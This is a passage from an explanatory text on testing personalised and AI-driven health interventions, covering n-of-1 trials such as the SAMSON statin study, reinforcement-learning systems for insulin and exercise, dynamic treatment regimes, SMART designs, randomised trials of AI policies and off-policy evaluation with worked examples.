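Walking may be one of these cases. *Feasibility Test of Personalized (N-of-1) Trials* describes an eight-week programme that gave middle-aged and older adults a series of techniques for changing their behaviour. Daily steps rose significantly for some people, fell significantly for others and didn't change for the rest. A model that let the effect vary between people fitted the data better than one that didn't. But steps also change over eight weeks with the weather and people's health, so some of the variation may not come from the techniques.

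### Statins and the nocebo effect

The most informative set of n-of-1 trials so far is SAMSON, a British study of statins, which lower cholesterol. Many people stop taking statins because of muscle pain or tiredness, yet in large blinded trials these symptoms were no more common with statins than with placebo. That average result does little to reassure a patient who has had the pain.

Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, recruited 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of symptoms that began within two weeks of starting them. Each received 12 bottles, one for each month of a year, in random order. Four bottles contained a statin, four identical placebo tablets and four nothing. Participants scored their symptoms every day on a phone app, from 0 for none to 100 for the worst imaginable, and could stop a month's tablets early if they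 felt too ill. Forty-nine completed the year.

The average scores were 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. People felt much worse when they took tablets, but 90% of the increase in score on the statin also occurred on placebo. Doctors call this a nocebo effect, harm caused by expecting harm. Participants cut short 22% of statin months and 17% of placebo months, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

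Without the months of empty bottles, nobody could have told whether people were reacting to the tablets or had the same aches all the time. The study also showed why a patient's own trial and error fails. Symptoms usually faded quickly when people stopped taking tablets, and they faded just as quickly after placebo as after the statin. Yet most patients and doctors would take relief after stopping a statin as proof that the statin was to blame.

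SAMSON was less successful at the individual level. The researchers had planned to calculate how much of the statin's effect on each person also occurred on placebo, by dividing the increase in score on placebo by the increase on the statin. For some people the increase on the statin was close to zero or even negative, which made the ratio unstable. For example, someone who scores 10 without tablets, 14 on placebo and 11 on the statin has a ratio of 4, but if the statin score were 9.5, the ratio would be −8. The individual ratios averaged 2.2, with a confidence interval from −62 to 67, so the researchers pooled everybody's scores before dividing. A simple difference between statin and placebo months would have been more stable, but four months of each is still not much data for one person.

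The average doesn't rule out real intolerance in a few people. Proto reports that two participants had disabling side effects in the months they took statins, and that these went away when they took placebo or no tablets. Another participant, whom the magazine calls Noah, felt so dreadful in the first months that he nearly dropped out, but he was taking placebo then and later felt fine on the statin. He went back to statins after seeing his results.

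Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 participants were taking statins again. This is encouraging because all of them had previously given up with no intention of restarting. But without a comparison group, we can't say how many would have restarted after a good conversation with a doctor. The study also tested only one drug at one dose, and excluded people whose symptoms take longer to appear. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* (Howard, Wood and Francis, 2022) reports that symptoms were also similar on statin and placebo in StatinWISE, another set of n-of-1 trials, though that study had no months without tablets.

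### Whether n-of-1 trials improve care

An n-of-1 trial can reach the right answer about a patient's treatment without making the patient any healthier. To find out whether these trials improve health, researchers have to randomise people to either an n-of-1 trial or ordinary care.

The PREEMPT study, which Richard Kravitz and colleagues published in 2018, tested n-of-1 trials in a study of 215 people with chronic muscle, joint or bone pain. Each person in the n-of-1 group chose two treatments to compare from eight categories, including anti-inflammatory drugs, opioids, massage and exercise. A phone app randomised the order, prompted them to switch and collected daily ratings. The main outcome was how much pain interfered with people's lives. Kravitz and Duan report that the n-of-1 group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The group reported significantly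 more involvement in decisions about medication. According to Proto, they also used fewer anti-inflammatory drugs, though no fewer opioids, and more of them had a meaningful improvement in functioning after six months.

Nobody in PREEMPT was blinded, and the patients rated their own pain and involvement in decisions, so they may have given more favourable ratings after spending weeks on the experiment. When the main outcome shows no clear effect, a few favourable secondary outcomes are also weak evidence.

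Other trials have done no better. *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* (Samuel, Wootton and colleagues, 2022) found 12 comparisons of n-of-1 trials with usual care, eight of them with published results. Only one showed a significant benefit in its main outcome, parents' acceptance of a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and that study hadn't properly randomised its participants. Most of the trials were too small to detect modest benefits. The largest, a study of irregular heartbeat run entirely through an app, recruited 446 people but lost nearly 30% of them.

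Guyatt himself has become doubtful about n-of-1 trials. He told Proto that if you randomise people to them or to usual care, "there isn't much of a difference in outcomes". His own service at McMaster ran 57 trials and got definite answers in 50, but the work was cumbersome and doctors eventually stopped referring patients. Selker, Cohen and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Useful and Sustainable Role for N-of-1 Trials in the Healthcare Ecosystem* that most such services disappeared when their research grants ended. Kravitz and Duan cite an Australian estimate of about A$23,000 to set up a protocol and A$600 for each patient.

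Patients don't always act on a trial's result. *Personalised Medicine Using N-of-1 Trials* (Chalmers, Smeeth and Goldacre, 2019) describes a national service in Australia. A year after the trial, treatment still agreed with the result in about 70% of trials for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, 45% for osteoarthritis and 32% for nerve pain. Some patients may have had good reasons to change treatment, such as a new drug or a change in their condition. But a result can't improve patients' health much if most of them no longer follow it a year later.

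The shrinkage example suggests another explanation. If most people are already on a treatment that suits them about as well as the alternative, very few will gain from a test. N-of-1 trials look most worthwhile when doctors or patients have a specific doubt, as with theophylline or statins, and the answer would clearly change the treatment.

### Where the method fails

The method needs an outcome that can go away and come back, so it can't use death or permanent injury. SAMSON could test whether statins cause muscle pain, but not whether they prevent a participant's heart attack, which is the reason for taking them. The treatment must also be reversible. This rules out operations and makes teaching hard to test, because a person can't easily unlearn a skill before the next period.

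The illness also has to stay fairly stable. In a fast or worsening disease, symptoms are worse in later periods whatever the treatment, and the patient may recover or die before the first switch. Kravitz and Duan contrast severe acute COVID-19, which is unsuitable for this reason, with long COVID, which lasts long enough for many switches. Some illnesses are stable but episodic. A person who has one seizure every two months would need treatment periods of many months to show any difference between treatments.

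Treatments that act or wear off slowly are also hard to test within one person. Bisphosphonates, which treat osteoporosis, stay in the body for so long that Kravitz and Duan call them a terrible candidate for these trials. By contrast, some drugs for Parkinson's disease work within minutes and wear off after a few hours, so a patient could compare two of them in days.

Single-person trials become impractical when a tailored AI system has many possible actions to choose from. Testing eight exercises for five weeks each takes 40 weeks. If the best exercise depends on whether the person is in a lot of pain that day, the time roughly doubles, and each further condition doubles it again. The person's health may well change before the trial is over. Comparing many options also increases the chance that the one that looks best only did well by luck.

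### A learning system as one of the treatments

In *Designing and evaluating an online reinforcement learning agent for physical exercise recommendations*, Meier, Ensari and Konigorski (2023) propose getting around this by treating the whole system as one treatment. Their example is endometriosis, a painful disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Exercise seems to help, but it isn't clear which kind is best for whom.

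The planned pilot lasts five weeks. After a week of recording, each patient spends two weeks following general exercise guidelines and two weeks following daily recommendations from a learning program, in random order. The program predicts how much each exercise will reduce the patient's pain two hours later, given her current pain and recent exercise. It then picks each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best, a method called Thompson sampling. The pilot compares two policies, so the comparison still works even though the program may recommend something different every day.

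All the published results are simulated. Meier and colleagues created 100 artificial patients for each of seven scenarios and each order of the two phases. When the choice of exercise made no difference to pain, the program did no better than the fixed guidelines, as it should. In the other six scenarios it reduced pain more than the guidelines did, even though it made only 14 recommendations to each patient. But in all six, the artificial patients' pain followed the program's own equation, sometimes with a few terms removed. The simulations therefore show that the program can learn quickly if its assumptions are roughly right, but real patients may not fit the equation at all.

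The pilot also couldn't show which policy suits an individual patient. Each patient switches policies only once, so only two orders are possible, and a randomisation test on one patient's data can't give a p-value below 1/2. The plan leaves no gap between the phases, although Meier and colleagues expect exercise to have delayed effects on hormones and inflammation. The program isn't quite the same treatment in both orders, because it starts with three weeks of data if it goes second and only one if it goes first. Combining many patients' results would reduce the influence of chance, but would again produce an average. To answer the question for one person, the researchers would have to alternate the phases several times and decide whether the program should keep what it has learned each time it returns.

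### Foundation models that suggest what to test

Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions*, give n-of-1 trials a different role. Foundation models are large AI models that developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Konigorski and colleagues ask when such a model could give the best advice to an individual without an experiment, and list three conditions, any one of which they consider sufficient:

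1. The treatment works for everyone all the time.
2. The model has enough information about the situation, and the treatment always works for everyone in that situation.
3. The model has enough information about both the situation and the patient, and is complex enough to have learned which treatment is best for every combination of the two.

The first two conditions need to be stricter, because a treatment that works for everyone may still not be the best one available. The third nearly assumes that the problem is already solved. It requires that everything important about the patient has been recorded, and that the model has learned what treatments cause, not just which patients tend to do well. Konigorski and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are demanding. They cite a study in which models predicted how people with schizophrenia would respond to treatment well within the trial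 that supplied their data, but no better than chance in other trials of the same treatments.

The paper therefore suggests that the model propose a few options and an n-of-1 trial test them. The trial's results then update the model's predictions for that person, just as the shrinkage formula combines a group average with a patient's own data. The paper illustrates this with an invented patient, Alice, who has 12 migraine days a month, and reports no real trial. The model gives magnesium a 30% chance of being her best option and regular sleep 32%. Both exceed the 25% threshold, so she tests them against a placebo over six two-week periods, two each for magnesium, regular sleep and the placebo. Afterwards, the probability that magnesium prevents at least two of her migraine days a month is 90%.

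Twelve weeks is unlikely to be enough for this. If Alice's migraine days occurred independently of each other, preventing two a month would lower the expected number in a two-week period from 5.6 to about 4.7, but chance alone would make the number vary with a standard deviation of about 1.8. With two periods per option, the difference between two options would have a standard error of about 1.8 days, twice the effect she is looking for. Reducing the standard error to half the effect would take about 30 periods, or more than a year, on each option. If her migraines came in clusters, it would take even longer. Twelve weeks could reveal a very large benefit, but for a benefit of two days a month, most of the 90% would have to come from the model's original prediction.

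The combined answer is then only as good as the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. If the model is overconfident, the experiment may hardly change its prediction. In the shrinkage example, a patient with a result of 8 points got an estimate of 3.5. If the model had made the same average prediction of 2 but wrongly put the variance of people's benefits at 1 instead of 4, her result would have had a weight of only 1/13, and the estimate would have been about 2.5.

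The automated part of the proposal would scale well. Software can randomise the order, send reminders, collect ratings and analyse the results for very little money, and PREEMPT showed that patients will use it. But each person still has to supply weeks or months of outcomes, and somebody has to make the placebos. Safety also limits what can be tested. Konigorski and colleagues would let people test lifestyle changes and supplements freely and common medicines under a clinician's supervision, but they rule out self-experiments with surgery or chemotherapy. This is in tension with their advice to save experiments for cases where the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

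They also suggest that an AI system could run such trials on itself, for instance by alternating between a formal and a casual style across a user's sessions. This suits the method much better than migraine does, because sessions are frequent, the change is easy to reverse and the outcome is immediate. The outcomes they mention are satisfaction, task success and engagement, but a user seeking health advice may prefer the version that is more pleasant to talk to, even if the other would do more for their health.

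## Testing the policy rather than each recommendation

The pilot that Meier and colleagues planned for endometriosis would treat a whole learning program as one treatment and compare it with fixed guidelines within each patient. Researchers can make the same comparison between groups of people. It is easy to conclude that they can't, by an argument like this:

1. A tailored system gives each person a different sequence of actions.
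2. A trial can test a treatment only if many people receive the same one.
3. Therefore no trial can test a tailored system.

Step 1 is usually true. For example, two HeartSteps users will almost never get the same 450 decisions. But step 2 is false, because people in one arm of a trial need to share only what the trial tests, which can be a rule instead of a drug or a dose. Researchers can randomise people to "follow the system" or to "usual care" and compare the groups' average outcomes.

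Trials of automatic insulin pumps already work this way. The pump reads a glucose sensor and keeps adjusting the dose, so two users would rarely get the same insulin hour by hour. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, a review, describes a trial that randomly assigned 319 people to such a pump or to their existing treatment. After 13 weeks, HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, had fallen by 0.9 percentage points in the automatic pump group and by 0.3 in the control group. Treatment also varied within the control group, where some people injected insulin several times a day and others used their own pumps.

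The argument is right that a trial like this can't show whether any particular sequence of doses was good. But a hospital deciding whether to adopt a system has to choose a rule for future patients, whose sequences nobody knows yet. The relevant number for that decision is the average outcome under the rule.

### The value of a regime

Si, Stephens and Moodie (2025), in *Information Borrowing from Partially Compatible Trajectories for Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, give the standard definitions and cite papers by Susan Murphy in 2003 and James Robins in 2004 for the framework. A dynamic treatment regime for T decisions is a list of rules:

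d = (d₁, d₂, …, d_T)

The rule d_t takes a person's history up to decision t, which consists of every measurement so far and every earlier action, and returns an action. Let Y^d be the outcome a person would have if they followed d from beginning to end. The value of the regime is the average of this outcome over the population:

V(d) = E[Y^d]

If researchers randomise people between the policy d and usual care, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates V(d) − V(usual care). This works even if no two people receive the same actions. Usual care is also a policy, though nobody has written it down, and its value depends on which doctors apply it.

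### Working backwards

Picking whatever works best at each step doesn't always produce the best regime, as an invented example shows. A clinic can start patients on treatment A or treatment B. 50% of patients respond to A, and 40% respond to B. Patients who respond stay on their treatment, and 80% of them are doing well a year later. For those who don't respond, the clinic can either switch to a third treatment or add to the first one.

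| First treatment | Second step for non-responders | Non-responders who do well | All patients who do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Switch | 30% | 55% |
| A | Add | 20% | 50% |
| B | Switch | 50% | 62% |
| B | Add | 35% | 53% |

The last column averages over responders and non-responders. For A followed by a switch, it is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. For B followed by a switch, it is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%. B is therefore the better first treatment, even though fewer patients respond to it, because its non-responders do much better on the next treatment than A's.

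A trial that compared A with B on early response would favor A. A second trial, in patients who hadn't responded to A, would show that switching beats adding. Both results would be correct, but the clinic would end up with a regime 7 points worse than the best one. B is the better start only if the right second step follows. If the clinic always adds a treatment after B, 53% of patients do well, fewer than with A followed by a switch.

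Backward induction avoids this mistake. It starts with the last decision, because no later choice can affect the result. For two decisions it has three steps:

1. For each history h₂ and each possible second action a₂, work out the average final outcome, Q₂(h₂, a₂).
2. For each history, keep the best of these: V₂(h₂) = max Q₂(h₂, a₂).
3. For each first action a₁, average V₂ over the histories that could follow it: Q₁(h₁, a₁) = E[V₂(H₂) | h₁, a₁]. Choose the a₁ with the highest result.

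In the example, step 2 gives 80% for responders, 30% for patients who didn't respond to A and 50% for those who didn't respond to B. Step 3 gives the 55% and 62%. With more decisions, the same calculation works backward one decision at a time.

The calculation requires the probabilities, which nobody knows exactly. Reinforcement learning methods solve the same kind of problem by computer, using samples of what happened after each action. Rawat warns that these methods lack the guarantees of the exact calculation and can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong.

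Even simple estimates can overstate a regime's value, because step 2 keeps the largest of several noisy numbers. Suppose switching and adding each help exactly 40% of non-responders, and researchers try each on 50 people. The better-looking option will show a success rate of about 44% on average. The exaggeration grows with more options. A learned policy therefore needs to be tested on people whose data weren't used to build it.

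### Randomising more than once

A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, or SMART, produces the data for this calculation. Researchers randomise people to a first treatment, see how they respond, and then randomise some or all of them again.

William Pelham, Gregory Fabiano and colleagues reported a good example in *Treatment Sequencing for Childhood ADHD* (2016). They treated 146 children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, aged 5 to 12, for one school year. They randomised the children to start with either a low dose of medication or behavioural treatment, in which parents attended eight group training sessions and teachers set up a daily report card. From the eighth week on, they re-randomised children who weren't doing well enough, either to more of the same treatment or to the other treatment in addition.

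By the end of the year, children who had begun with behavioural treatment broke fewer classroom rules per hour than those who had begun with medication. Even among children who received both treatments, adding medication to behavioural treatment worked better than adding behavioural treatment to medication. One likely reason is that parents attended far fewer training sessions when the training came second. A trial of medication against behavioural treatment, with no second stage, could not have shown this effect of order.

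Estimating how well a regime works from a SMART requires weighting the patients. Suppose 400 patients join a SMART of treatments A and B from the invented clinic, and 200 of them start on A. Of these, 100 respond, and 80 of the responders do well. The researchers assign half of the 100 non-responders to switching and half to adding, and 15 of the 50 who switch do well. The 50 who switched followed the regime "start with A, switch if it fails", and so did all 100 responders, because they never needed the second step. A simple average over these 150 people gives 95/150, or 63%, which is too high because it leaves out half of the non-responders. Counting each person who switched twice corrects for this and gives (80 + 30)/200, or 55%. In general, each person gets a weight of one divided by the probability of the actions they received.

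This works for two or three decisions but not for hundreds. If researchers flip a coin at each of ten decisions, only about one person in 1,024 will follow any given regime throughout. With the 450 decisions in HeartSteps, nobody would. A system that makes that many decisions needs the simpler design, in which researchers randomise each person once, to either the whole policy or an alternative.

### Three small trials of policies learned from records

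Few developers have run trials of their policies. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 health studies in which a computer learned a policy from past data and found that only three, all of them small, had tested that policy prospectively in people.

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built an insulin dosing system from the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. They then used it for five days on 16 inpatients with type 2 diabetes. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and time in the target range rose from 61% on the first day to 86% on the last. But there was no control group, and because these patients were in hospital to get their blood sugar under control, doctors would probably have lowered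 it without the system.

The second system helps men train their pelvic muscles after prostate surgery, which often causes incontinence. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, gave it to 16 men for three months. The median number of leaks fell from seven a day to four. Again there was no control group, and this kind of incontinence typically lasts 3 to 12 months, so many of the men might have improved anyway. Fan and colleagues call their findings exploratory, which seems right. They designed the system to keep men training steadily and safely, rather than to reduce leaks directly.

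Only the third trial had a comparison. Some people with Parkinson's disease have electrodes in the brain that deliver constant electrical stimulation. Gao, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) built controllers that adjust its strength every two seconds in response to a brain signal associated with the disease (*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*). In training, a controller lost 1 point whenever the brain signal was too strong and up to 0.3 points depending on the strength of the stimulation. Four patients came in about once a month and tried two to four controllers per visit, with a session of constant stimulation between controllers. Sessions lasted 5 to 20 minutes.

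The controllers used 20% to 55% less energy than constant stimulation. In most comparisons, the brain signal, hand movement, tremor and patients' own ratings did not differ significantly. The trial had too little data to support Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the controllers work about as well. It could probably have detected a complete loss of benefit, though, because most of the same measures did differ significantly in a few short sessions without stimulation. The team also retrained controllers between visits, so the results describe a series of policies rather than a single one that a patient could take home.

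### Larger trials with a comparison group

Bigger trials with comparison groups have had less impressive results.

Several of the researchers behind the 16-patient insulin trial also worked on *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). They randomised 149 inpatients with type 2 diabetes at three hospitals in China to insulin doses from an AI system or from senior doctors. Over five days, patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the system and 73.6% with the doctors. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0.

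This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a preset margin, in this case 6 points. The interval excludes a loss that large, so the trial shows that the system's doses were about as good as the specialists', but not that they were better. The specialists were three doctors with more than ten years of experience, who also co-wrote the study. A hospital without such doctors might gain more from the system, though the trial didn't test that. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*, a review, lists a similar trial in type 1 diabetes by Nimri and colleagues (2020), where time in range was 50.2% with automated dose adjustments and 51.6% with doctors' adjustments.

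A year-long diabetes prevention trial also found nearly equal results in its two groups. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, another review, describes how Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025) randomised 368 overweight adults with prediabetes to an automated programme or a human coach. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* reports that the automated programme gave personalised advice and adaptive notifications through an app. In the automated group, 31.7% of people met a combined target for weight, activity and blood sugar, compared with 31.9% in the coached group.

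That trial randomised people to a referral, whether or not they took it up. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports that 93% of those referred to the app started the programme, compared with 83% of those referred to a coach. The app may have made up for weaker advice by getting more people to begin. For a health service deciding where to refer people, that higher uptake is part of the app's benefit, but it means the tie isn't evidence that the app's advice is as good as a coach's.

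The largest trial tested walking prompts. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, randomised 13,463 American users of Fitbit activity trackers to four groups. One group got no prompts from the study, and the other three got one a day. A random draw picked the theme and time for the first of these groups, a fixed rule based on a survey did so for the second, and a learning program for the third. The average daily steps of the 7,711 people in the analysis were:

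| Prompts | Month before | Second month | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,660 | 5,949 | 289 |
| Random | 5,594 | 5,948 | 353 |
| Fixed rule | 5,615 | 5,969 | 354 |
| Learning program | 5,606 | 6,096 | 490 |

In Lee and colleagues' study, people using the learning program gained 490 steps, but people who got no prompts gained 289. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the program with all 490. Before-and-after results like those from the two 16-person trials can easily mislead in the same way.

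The learning program's estimated advantage over no prompts was 210 steps a day, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.01). But this wasn't one of the four comparisons that the team had planned as the main test, and none of those four showed a significant difference at two months. The program's estimated advantage over random prompts was 147 steps, with a margin of error from about 15 fewer to about 310 more. It had done better in the first month, when it beat all three other groups by more than 200 steps. Lee and colleagues present the trial as early evidence that the approach works. A more cautious reading is that the program's prompts probably increased walking a little, but the trial doesn't establish whether learning which prompt to send has a lasting advantage over picking one at random.

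The missing participants add to the doubt, because the analysis included only 57% of those randomised. Some exclusions are harmless because they depended on step counts from before the trial. But about 3,000 people withdrew or recorded too little data, and withdrawals were most common in the group without prompts. If people who walked less were more likely to drop out, and did so at different rates in different groups, the groups are no longer comparable.

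*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) found no overall benefit from using a learning program to choose text messages for people with depression and anxiety. The trial analysed 1,121 adults who spent 60 days in one of three groups. A learning program chose each day's tip for one group, a tip was drawn at random for another, and the third received only a daily question about their mood. Depression symptoms fell by 25% across the three groups combined, with no significant difference between them.

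The program may have had too little data to tailor its messages. It had about 20 options, choosing among six kinds of tip, or no tip, at three times of day, and each person's data covered only 60 days. The messages it sent look much like the random ones. In both groups, each kind of tip went out about eight times per person, and nobody got any one kind more than 18 times. The trial is therefore good evidence against this program but only weak evidence against learned messages in general.

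### What an average can hide

A policy can pass a trial and still harm many people. Suppose a system improves outcomes by 10 points for 80% of patients and worsens them by 15 points for the other 20%. The average effect is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = +5 points, so the system would pass a large enough trial.

Counting very bad outcomes may not reveal the problem either. Suppose patients' scores under usual care follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, and a score more than 30 points below the usual-care average means serious trouble. About 6.7% of patients would be in serious trouble under usual care. With the system, this falls to 2.3% among those it helps and rises to 22.7% among those it harms, which gives 6.4% overall. The overall rate is slightly lower than before, even though serious trouble has become more than three times as common among the one patient in five whom the system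 harms.

If the harmed patients share a recorded trait, such as kidney disease, researchers can detect the harm by comparing the two arms within that group. In a trial of 500 people, about 100 would have the trait, and a loss of 15 points would be nearly four times the standard error. The developers could then change the policy to leave these patients on usual care, which would raise the average gain from 5 points to 8. If nobody recorded the trait, researchers can't identify these patients from the trial.

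Checking many subgroups after a trial brings back the risk of overfitting. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues found that people with minimal to mild depression seemed to benefit from the learning program. Since there was no clear difference overall, the program might have been slightly worse for people with more severe symptoms, or the apparent benefit might be due to chance. They hadn't planned this comparison, so only a new trial could settle it.

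Averages can also hide harm within one person. A patient whose blood glucose swings between too high and too low can have a good average, and very low glucose is dangerous even when brief. Ying and colleagues therefore counted low readings separately, and found no clear difference between the groups. Nobody in either group had a severe episode, but with 75 patients in the AI group, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. Detecting rare harms requires much larger trials, or monitoring after the system is in use.

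### Which system the result describes

A trial's result applies to the version of the AI model that people used. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers keep that version fixed for the whole study, and that readers treat the findings as evidence about one specific configuration. A later version may well be better, but the old trial can't show this.

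When a policy keeps learning during a trial, researchers can hold the learning procedure fixed and test that instead. Lee and colleagues retrained their program every week on the data of everyone in its group, so people who joined in June got a different policy from people who joined in February. Their trial tested the learning procedure, which stayed the same. But one person's steps affected the prompts that others received later. The participants therefore weren't fully independent, so some of the results may look more certain than they are, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

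The software may also fail to do what its designers intended. In the text-message trial, a coding error kept 97 people from getting the messages that the learning program should have sent, and the researchers removed them from the analysis. Removing people from only one group can make the groups less comparable. It also leaves out the effect of errors, which a health service that buys such a program will face too. The removal is understandable, though, if the question is how well the program works when it runs correctly.

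People who follow a system's advice often receive other support along with it. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions*, a review, describes a six-month trial in which Ben-Yacov and colleagues randomised 225 adults with prediabetes to a diet based on an algorithm's predictions or to a Mediterranean diet. Blood sugar improved more with the algorithm's diet. But that group also had glucose monitoring linked to an app that gave them feedback, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from the algorithm. A control group with the same monitor and app, but a standard diet, would have shown this.

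The tested system also includes the staff. In both insulin trials, doctors reviewed each recommendation before the patient got the dose. They accepted 90.2% of the advice in the 16-patient trial and 98.9% in the larger one. High acceptance might mean that the advice was good, that it was close to what the doctors would have done anyway, or that they had stopped checking it carefully. Wang and colleagues trained their system partly to imitate doctors, which makes the second explanation plausible for that system.

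When staff reject more of the advice, the result is harder to interpret. If a system's advice gains patients 10 points when doctors follow it, but doctors ignore 40% of it at random, the trial will show a gain of only 6 points. If they mainly ignore the bad advice, the gain may be larger than if they followed everything, but a hospital that later removed the doctors' review would lose this protection. Doctors who treat both groups may also start to copy the system's advice when treating control patients, which makes the system's effect look smaller. Randomising whole wards or clinics can prevent this but requires more patients.

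### When there are too few people

Testing the policy removes the need for many people on the same treatment, but it still requires many people. The two regimes in the invented clinic had success rates of 62% and 55%. A trial would need about 770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only 200 people in a country have the condition, no such trial is possible there. A trial with a little over 20 people in each group could detect a rise in the success rate from 40% to 80%, but few treatments help that much.

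If the condition is stable, each patient can alternate between the system and usual care several times, as in an n-of-1 trial, so the trial needs fewer patients. If the system advises people with many different rare conditions, researchers can randomise all of them together and test one policy across the whole group. The result would help a hospital that sees a similar mix of patients, but it would be weak evidence about any single condition, because a system could do well on average and still give bad advice for a disease that only three participants had.

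## Estimating a policy's value from past records

Most policies that a computer learns from health records never reach a trial, so their developers estimate each policy's value from the records themselves. This is difficult because clinicians made the decisions in those records, and the new policy would often lead to different ones. Off-policy evaluation means estimating one policy's value from data collected under another, called the behaviour policy.

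### Reweighting a single decision

Suppose a hospital has these invented records of 1,000 patients with an infection.

| Severity | Treatment | Patients | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Drug | 100 | 90 |
| Mild | No drug | 400 | 320 |
| Severe | Drug | 400 | 200 |
| Severe | No drug | 100 | 30 |

Overall, 64% of patients recovered. The hospital wants to know how many would recover if everyone got the drug. Of the 500 patients who got it, 58% recovered, compared with 70% of those who didn't. But doctors gave the drug mainly to severe cases, and it raised the recovery rate at each level of severity. If everyone got it, we would expect 90% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe ones to recover, or 70% overall.

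Importance sampling reaches the same answer by giving each record a weight. The weight is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy, divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Doctors treated one in five mild patients, so each treated mild patient gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and counts as five people. Each treated severe patient gets 1/0.8 = 1.25. Untreated patients get 0 because the new policy treats everyone. Among treated patients, 90 mild and 200 severe patients recovered, so the weighted recoveries add up to 5 × 90 + 1.25 × 200 = 700 out of 1,000 patients, or 70%.

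If π is the new policy, μ the behaviour policy and Y_i the outcome of patient i, the estimate from n records is

V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σ w_i Y_i, where w_i = π(a_i | h_i) / μ(a_i | h_i)

In an experiment such as HeartSteps, the software sets μ, so the probabilities are known. In medicine, as *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) points out, μ is current clinical practice, and analysts have to estimate it from the same records.

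The basic estimate is sensitive to luck. If doctors who normally treat 20% of mild cases had happened to treat 120 of them instead of 100, with 108 recoveries, the estimate would jump to 79%. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V(π) ≈ Σ w_i Y_i / Σ w_i

The weights now add up to 1,100, so the estimate is 790/1,100, or 72%. This version is slightly biased in small samples, but it usually varies much less.

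### Three assumptions

These calculations are correct only under three assumptions.

The recorded actions must be well defined. If "exercise" means ten minutes of stretching for some patients and an hour in the gym for others, the estimate applies to that mixture, and a new system may recommend something else under the same name. The estimate also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome, which is often false for vaccination. Advisory systems are harder to evaluate because records usually show what patients received, while the system only gives advice, which some patients will ignore.

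The records must also include similar situations in which doctors took the actions the new policy would take. This condition is called overlap. Suppose the doctors had treated every severe case. We could still estimate the value of treating everyone from the records, but not the value of treating no one. Weighted importance sampling would give 80% for treating no one, which is the recovery rate of untreated mild cases alone. One warning sign is that the weights would add up to only about 500 for 1,000 patients. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *POLAR* that such gaps are common in clinical records because guidelines and doctors' preferences rule out some treatments for some patients.

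Finally, there must be no hidden confounding. If the hospital hadn't recorded severity, an analyst would see only that half the patients got the drug, give each treated patient a weight of 2, and conclude that 58% would recover if everyone were treated. That is lower than the recovery rate under current practice, when treating everyone would actually raise it. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, stress that no statistical test can confirm that the records contain every confounder, so someone who knows the disease has to judge. They add that analysts can lose a recorded confounder when they compress a long medical history into a few summary variables.

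Randomisation removes this worry only for the decisions that researchers randomised. STAR*D, a trial of depression treatments with 4,041 adults, randomly assigned each patient a specific treatment, but only from the kinds that the patient was willing to accept. As Rawat explains, the choice between switching drugs and adding a second one was therefore not random. An analyst comparing those two strategies must make the same assumption as with ordinary records.

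### Why long sequences use up the data

When a policy makes several decisions, the weight of a record is the product of the ratios for each decision:

w = [π(a₁ | h₁) / μ(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [π(a_T | h_T) / μ(a_T | h_T)]

If the policy recommends a single action at each decision, one mismatch makes the product zero and the record doesn't count. When clinicians took the recommended action half the time at each of 10 decisions, only 1 record in 1,024 counts, as in a SMART with ten 50:50 randomizations. A database of 20,000 patients would then leave about 20, and if half of them recovered, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points. With 20 decisions, there would probably be no matching record. Closer agreement only delays this loss of records. If clinicians took the recommended action 90% of the time, 35% of records would match after 10 decisions, but only 0.5% after 50.

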